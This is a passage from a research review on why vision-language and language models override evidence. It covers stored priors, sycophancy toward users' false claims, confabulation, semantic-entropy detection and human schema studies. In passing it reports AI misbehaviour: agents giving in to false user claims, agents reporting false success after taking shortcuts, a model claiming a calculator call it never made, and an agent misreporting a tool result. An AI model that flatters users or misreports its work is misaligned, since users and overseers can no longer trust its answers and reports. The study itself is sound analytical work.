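Removing random heads from the same layers lowered the rate of false counts by less than 6 points. Ordinary counting barely changed in two models and improved by about 4 points in LLaVA-OneVision, so the removal didn't work by damaging the models overall. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use the same language model with different vision encoders, and their two most influential heads were the same, which suggests that the copying comes from the language model.

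It is still unclear whether removing these heads would also make models rely less on stored priors. The researchers tested colours by asking for a description of "the purple banana" when the photo showed a yellow one. Removing the heads cut the share of answers that repeated the false colour from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. But bananas are usually yellow, so the corrected answers could have come from the prior instead of the photo.

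Two other results suggest that the copying heads contribute little to the prior. Accuracy on POPE, where models often name absent objects that fit the scene, rose by at most one point. The most influential heads were in the first layer, whereas the heads that Lietzow and colleagues found to supply an object's usual colour were mostly in the second half of the network. The two studies tested different models, so this comparison is only suggestive. A better test would remove the copying heads and ask a neutral question about a blue banana. If the model still answered "yellow" as often as before, those heads would not be the source of the prior.

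### Users who misdescribe a picture

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, added misleading remarks to POPE questions. For instance, after asking whether a photo contained a dog, the user would add, "It seems like there isn't." Accuracy fell by 10 to 38 points, depending on the model and the type of question. Step-by-step reasoning, more detailed instructions and having the model criticise its own answer are all used against hallucination in general, but they mostly failed to restore accuracy here.

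One method for reducing sycophancy has a language model rewrite the question without the user's opinion, then applies contrastive decoding, subtracting the logits for the leading question from those for the neutral one. On questions about objects that fit the scene but were absent, this raised Qwen-VL's accuracy from 49.0% to 85.6%. Most of the gain probably comes from the rewriting, because the original neutral questions scored 82.2% without subtraction. Rewriting can't remove the model's own prior, and it discards the user's remark even when the remark is correct.

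Users' claims seem to influence models more when the models perceive an image poorly. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) gave VLMs a user's opinion with either an image or a written description that contained the answer. GPT-4o changed its answer in 12.4% of cases with images and 7.5% with text. For the largest InternVL2 model, the rates were 13.1% and 0.1%. Models also changed their answers more often when the images had lower resolution. The descriptions stated the relevant detail, so part of the gap between images and text reflects the text task being easier. Poor perception could also make models rely more on what is typical, in which case better vision would reduce both this error and sycophancy, even if they had separate causes.

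Some tests of sycophancy also mix the two influences. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) describes prompts in which a self-described video expert makes a false but plausible claim about a video. Models often agreed, but they might have found some of the claims likely even without the expert.

*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) uses "visual sycophancy" for a different error. In its tests, the image is blank. In 28.1% of 9,000 cases, the model detected that the image was missing but still invented an answer. This is closer to a prior-driven error, because the user makes no claim about the image for the model to follow.

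A model's written reasoning may help show how a user's claim affected the answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) lists several signs of sycophancy. A model might describe six legs on the five-legged dog to match the user's claim, or it might count five and then answer "six" without citing anything new in the picture. In the second case, the model evidently perceived the fifth leg.

### Claims that a repository contradicts

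Parikh also tested coding agents in small code repositories. In some scenarios, the user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Parikh counted how often an agent went along with the claim without mentioning the contradiction. Claude Code, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did so in six replies, while Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so every time.

The harness also made a difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along in all six replies in one harness and in three of six in another. Six replies are too few to estimate a rate, since an agent that went along 20% of the time would have about a one in four chance of never doing so in six replies. But the difference between zero of six and six of six is too large to dismiss as chance.

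This test doesn't separate sycophancy from the prior either, because the user's claim might match how most repositories work. Suppose the documentation says a server uses port 9100, but the user insists on 8080, a common choice. An agent that uses 8080 could be following either the user or convention. To tell which, a tester could have the user insist on an unusual port, such as 7313, or make no claim.

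The agents that went along with users reported false success much less often. Codex accepted all six false claims, but it took a shortcut and reported the job as done in at most two of 12 other runs. The numbers are small and false success can have several causes, but there is little sign here that a general disregard for evidence explains both behaviors.

### The case for a common cause

*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats three errors as one problem: ignoring a document, giving the usual answer about an altered picture, and deferring to a user. In each case, sources of information disagree and the model follows the wrong one. If models are generally weak at sticking to evidence, models that often make one of these errors should often make the others, and a remedy for one should help with the others.

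In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) measured two of these errors in the same five VLMs. They asked the models whether a photo of a baseball game with no cap in it contained a baseball cap, and what logo was on the batter's cap. The first question tests whether a model reports a typical object that is absent, and the second adds the user's false assumption that the object is there. The table shows how often each model correctly said that the object was absent or rejected the assumption.

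| Model | Absent object that fits the scene | False assumption about that object |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo 7B | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 54.6% | 6.3% |

Models that did well on one question tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93. But both questions concern the same plausible object, so the prior affects both scores and makes some correlation inevitable. Asking about the writing on a statue that isn't there would test the effect of the user's assumption with much less influence from the prior.

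Training experiments give clearer evidence that learning to challenge the user's assumptions mostly does little to correct the model's own. A training method called Antidote raised LLaVA-1.5's rate of rejecting false assumptions from 5.9% to 81.8%, but its accuracy on absent objects that fit the scene fell from 58.5% to 53.9%. Khayatan and colleagues' own training raised Qwen2-VL's rate of rejecting false assumptions from 58.0% to 80.4%, while its accuracy on the absent objects fell slightly, from 85.3% to 83.3%. The same training improved both scores in LLaVA-1.5, but the training data included direct questions about absent objects. The one sign of transfer was that Antidote reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that named an absent object from 53% to 22%.

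### Why less sycophancy can mean more reliance on the prior

Evidence from inside models also suggests that the pattern differs from sycophancy. Tang and colleagues trained probes to identify whether a model was handling a conflict between image and prior, image and text, or prior and text. The probes usually told the three apart, though they sometimes confused the two that involve images. Each kind of conflict came from different examples, so the probes may partly have recognised the type of task. Sycophancy may also involve more than one mechanism. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) report three forms that produce very similar text but rely on different attention circuits.

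An attempt to remove sycophancy provides the strongest evidence against a general weakness. Shapira and colleagues used examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 weights in each of two small language models, and set those weights to zero. The models then gave in to users less often and did about as well as before on general tasks. But they became less likely to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools when their first answer was wrong.

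When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, they found about a third of the weights selected for sycophancy. By comparison, repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples recovered 70% to 85% of them, so the one-third overlap is substantial but far from complete. Sycophancy therefore shares part of its mechanism with the useful ability to learn from the input, an ability that a model fails to use when it makes a prior-driven error.

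The same trade-off appears in larger models and with other remedies. Opus 5 followed users much less than Sonnet 5 did, but it also accepted only 27% of answers from sources described as trustworthy, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Prompts that warned models against sycophancy reduced both kinds of switching. When Pi and colleagues trained a VLM to resist misleading users, it also began to reject users' corrections of its mistakes.

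In text, then, a model can make one error by changing its mind too reluctantly and the other by changing it too readily. This explanation doesn't apply directly to the five-legged dog, because the picture and the user's claim are both part of the input. A model that relies more on its input might count the fifth leg, or it might believe a user who says there are six.

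## How the pattern relates to confabulation

In medicine, confabulation means producing false memories or explanations without intending to deceive. It usually results from brain damage or certain kinds of dementia. A patient who has spent the week in hospital might describe going to work the day before, or say that the nurses are colleagues. Some patients do this only when asked a question, and others do it unprompted. They tend to be very confident in their account and to stand by it even when shown evidence against it.

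The term "confabulation" seems to fit a model that calls a blue banana yellow, because the model makes a false statement fluently and without any obvious plan to mislead. But AI researchers use the term in two senses, and the narrower one excludes many prior-driven errors.

### Loose and narrow senses in AI

In the loose sense, confabulation means little more than hallucination. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), for example, uses the term for statements a model makes up. An invented name for a café and a wrong leg count could both be confabulations in this sense, whatever their causes.

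*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) restricts the term "confabulation" to claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. In the paper's example, a model asked the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

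They exclude systematic failures of reasoning, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and common misconceptions that a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently. They argue that these have different mechanisms and that calling them all hallucinations is unhelpful. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* keeps this narrow sense and attributes confabulation to the model answering without enough knowledge.

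Patients who confabulate in the medical sense often hold on to a false account, whereas a model that confabulates in the narrow sense may give a different account each time.

### How semantic entropy works

To detect arbitrary answers, Farquhar and colleagues measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning:

1. They ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, and sample each answer at a temperature of 1.
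2. They group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. A language model makes these judgements.
3. They estimate the probability *p* of each group and calculate the entropy of the groups.

In the simplest version, *p* is a group's share of the samples, and the sum runs over all groups:

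semantic entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

Suppose someone asks when an obscure treaty was signed, and the model gives ten different dates in ten samples. Each date has a *p* of 0.1 and adds 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of 2.30, the highest possible value with ten samples. Now suppose someone shows the model a picture of a five-legged dog, and it answers "four legs" ten times. All ten answers fall into one group with a *p* of 1, and since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0.

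| Ten answers | Groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different dates | Ten | 2.30 |
| Nine "four" and one "five" | Two | 0.33 |
| Ten "four", all wrong | One | 0 |
| Ten "five", all right | One | 0 |

Ten wrong answers of "four" get the same score as ten right answers of "five", because the score is calculated from the answers alone, without the photo. This detector can therefore miss an error that the model's prior produces consistently. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar acknowledged the limitation: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

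Weaker priors are easier to detect because repeated samples vary more. If "yellow" leads "blue" by only one logit, ten samples will all be "yellow" only about 4% of the time. But if "four" has a probability of 95%, ten samples will all be "four" about 60% of the time.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer. However, Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when they had the passages. The models had no evidence that their priors could override, so the result is weak evidence about errors like the one with the dog.

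### Stable errors in later tests

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors in which a model gave the same wrong answer in its greedy output and in all 15 samples. On trivia and science questions, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for detecting these. Most of that drop follows from the selection criterion, since semantic entropy measures how much answers vary and the researchers chose errors where the answers didn't vary.

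On the science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied than smaller ones did, but about as many stable errors, or slightly more. Stable errors could therefore make up a growing share of the total as models improve.

Other studies suggest that such errors are common, though the estimates vary widely:

- *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave identical output in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on one dataset.
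- *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that on some datasets, nearly half of the questions for which every sample had the same meaning had wrong answers.
- *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured the share of hallucinations for which all samples fell into one group. It ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries.

The figure for financial summaries may partly reflect how the summaries were grouped. Two summaries can agree on almost everything and differ in one invented number, and that difference is lost if a judge groups them together. For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues instead split the text into claims and wrote questions about each one.

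Token probabilities can reveal some of the errors that semantic entropy misses. Among questions with only one group of answers, *From Tokens to Semantics* found that token probabilities showed more uncertainty for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of these hallucinations looked more certain than the typical correct answer.

Asking a second model may also help, but probably not with the dog's leg count. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. Tan and colleagues' probe also detected stable errors better when they added a second model's hidden states. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, however, all five models tended to give the typical leg count, so a second model with the same prior would often confirm the wrong answer.

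### Tests with images that contradict the prior

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on images meant to expose a model's priors. One of its datasets, ViLP, comes from *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) and has 300 questions, each with one image that fits the usual answer and two that contradict it. Without any image, GPT-4o gave the usual answer to 92% of the questions in one version of the test.

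Huy and colleagues also proposed a variant that uses random noise to alter the image slightly before sampling each answer. This variant measures how far apart in meaning the groups of answers are, as well as the size of each group. The table shows the AUC of each method.

| Images | Model | Semantic entropy | Variant with noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLP | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| ViLP | Gemma 3 4B | 0.660 | 0.665 |
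| *Vision Language Models are Biased* | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| *Vision Language Models are Biased* | Gemma 3 4B | 0.700 | 0.776 |

The result for Qwen2.5-VL on ViLP is close to what a strong prior would produce. If the model gives the usual answer every time, it is right about typical images and wrong about the others with equal consistency, so entropy can't separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

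The detector did better on the second benchmark, which is surprising because that benchmark includes the five-legged animals. One possible reason is that small models make many errors that don't come from the prior. In the benchmark's tests, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL gave the typical answer less often than the larger one. Plain miscounts may vary more between samples, which would make them easier to detect. Huy and colleagues also describe the pictures only as the benchmark's "original split" of 458 samples, so it is unclear how many were altered.

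They also examined just the questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly about the contradictory ViLP images. They applied the logit lens to the image tokens to estimate how certain the model's representation of each image was. Semantic entropy was high when the representation was uncertain but low when it was certain, even though those answers were also wrong. Adding noise to the images raised semantic entropy in the cases where the representation had been certain.

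Adding noise to an image can expose an answer that depends on fine details. It should be much less effective when the prior alone determines the answer, because a model that says every dog has four legs will say the same when the image is slightly noisy. The small gain for Gemma 3 on ViLP might reflect errors caused by the prior, but the test didn't measure how each answer depended on it.

Results from Sun and colleagues also suggest that wrong counts are rarely arbitrary. GPT-5 gave the usual count for 84.5% of altered pictures and a different wrong count for only 0.4%. The prompts mentioned the usual fact first, and the figures cover answers about different pictures rather than repeated answers about the same one. Still, an arbitrary process would have produced a wider range of wrong counts.

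There is less evidence about documents that contradict a model's memory. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes research that used semantic entropy for conflicts within a model's memory, such as facts that change over time, but a separate measure for conflicts between memory and a document. None of these studies tested semantic entropy on altered passages like those of Longpre and colleagues. If a model answers "Germany" ten times when the passage names Taiwan, its semantic entropy will be zero, as in the dog example. How often models answer this consistently on altered passages has yet to be measured.

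### Filling a gap and overriding evidence

A model fills a gap when its input doesn't determine the answer and it supplies one anyway, from a stored fact or a guess. It overrides evidence when its input does determine the answer but it gives a different one. Either error can be stable or arbitrary. The table gives a likely example of each combination.

| | Answer varies between samples | Answer stays the same |
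|---|---|---|
| Fills a gap | A made-up name for a café | Metformin in the summary of a note that mentions only diabetes |
| Overrides evidence | "Yellow" for a blue banana, with a lead of one logit | "Four" for a five-legged dog |

Semantic entropy can detect the errors in the middle column, and it gives no warning of those in the last.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced one way a model comes to fill a gap. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model didn't recognise the name and declined to answer. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

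Attribution graphs suggested that the model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features activates whenever a user asks the assistant something, and an unfamiliar name makes them more active. Features linked to known people and known answers suppress this group, which lets the model answer.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty. But activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the changes had to be very strong to have an effect. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

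Several of the same "known answer" features were weakly active in an error that occurred without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Once the researchers had suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. Apparently, recognising Karpathy's name was enough to suppress its default of declining, even though it didn't know the answer.

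Failing to decline is only half of the error, since the model must also produce an answer. It had no good candidate for Batkin, so the sport it named was arbitrary, but it had a plausible one for Karpathy because he and the paper it named are both well known in deep learning. Semantic entropy would miss the error if the model named that paper every time, though the researchers didn't report how often it did.

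In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied this difference on a larger scale. They sorted wrong answers by how much the model's output changed when they blocked attention to the subject's name. A large change meant the answer relied on an association with the subject, as when a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. A small change suggested a guess, such as "Portland" for the little-known Brenda Johnston.

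In Llama 3 8B, existing detectors separated the guesses from correct answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, but their AUC was only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors based on associations. These association errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. This fits the Karpathy case, where familiarity with a name makes an answer more likely without making it right. Training the model to decline also worked better for the guesses, with refusal rates of 82% for guesses and 33% for association errors.

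However, such errors don't always come from missing knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. In one setting, about 20% of a Mistral model's hallucinations passed the threshold for high certainty.

Better recognition of gaps in its knowledge would do little to correct the model's error about the five-legged dog. The photo contains the answer, so the model shouldn't decline to answer, and a dog is as familiar as Michael Jordan. The model would have to give more weight to the fifth leg, or detect it in the first place.

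Adding facts to a summary that the source doesn't include fills gaps, whereas replacing a name in the source with a more familiar one overrides evidence.

Invented tool results can both fill a gap and contradict the record. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23423, and it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The attribution graph suggested that it was guessing the number. The guess filled a gap, because no tool had returned a number. The claim about the calculator contradicted the record, which contained no such call. Agents' reports of work they never did contradict the record in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 overrode a result in its input when it reported 491 although its tool had returned 492.

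### Retold stories and an office without books

Psychologists studied similar errors in healthy people long before language models existed. In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett asked 20 people to read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", twice. They wrote it down from memory after 15 minutes and again after longer intervals, sometimes years. Their versions became shorter and more conventional. For example, canoes became boats, and seal hunting became fishing. Bartlett gave individual examples instead of error rates, so the study shows what kinds of changes people make but not how often.

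Bartlett explained the changes with schemas, organised knowledge that people use to make sense of new information. Brewer and Nakamura later reviewed this theory in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas* (1984) and described schemas as higher-order cognitive structures. A schema for an office, for instance, would include a desk, a chair and probably some books.

William Brewer and James Treyens tested that example in *Role of Schemata in Memory for Places* (1981). They had participants wait in what appeared to be a graduate student's office. The office had typical furniture and a few odd objects, including a skull, but no books. After about 35 seconds, an experimenter took each participant to another room. There, 30 of the participants wrote down everything they remembered about the office.

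Of the 30 participants, 29 recalled the desk and the chair, but only eight recalled the skull. Nine recalled books that weren't there. These nine all added the same object, one that most offices have, much as a captioning model adds a fork to a laid table. In this respect the parallel with prior-driven errors is close, because in both cases an expectation fills in the report and nothing suggests an intent to deceive.

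The parallel is weaker on evidence, because the people in both studies had to work from memory. The participants could no longer see the office, and Bartlett's readers no longer had the story. Filling gaps in a fading memory with what is typical will often give the right answer. A model describing a photo still has the photo in its input while it writes. A closer human equivalent of the five-legged dog would be a participant who stands in the office, looks around and still lists books.

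The leg-counting test with human participants in *Vision Language Models are Biased* suggests that people rarely make that kind of mistake when they have time to look. Forgetting can't explain the model's error about the five-legged dog, because the fifth leg is still in the input when the model answers "four". The memory experiments are a better match for an agent that writes its report after earlier tool results have dropped out of its context.
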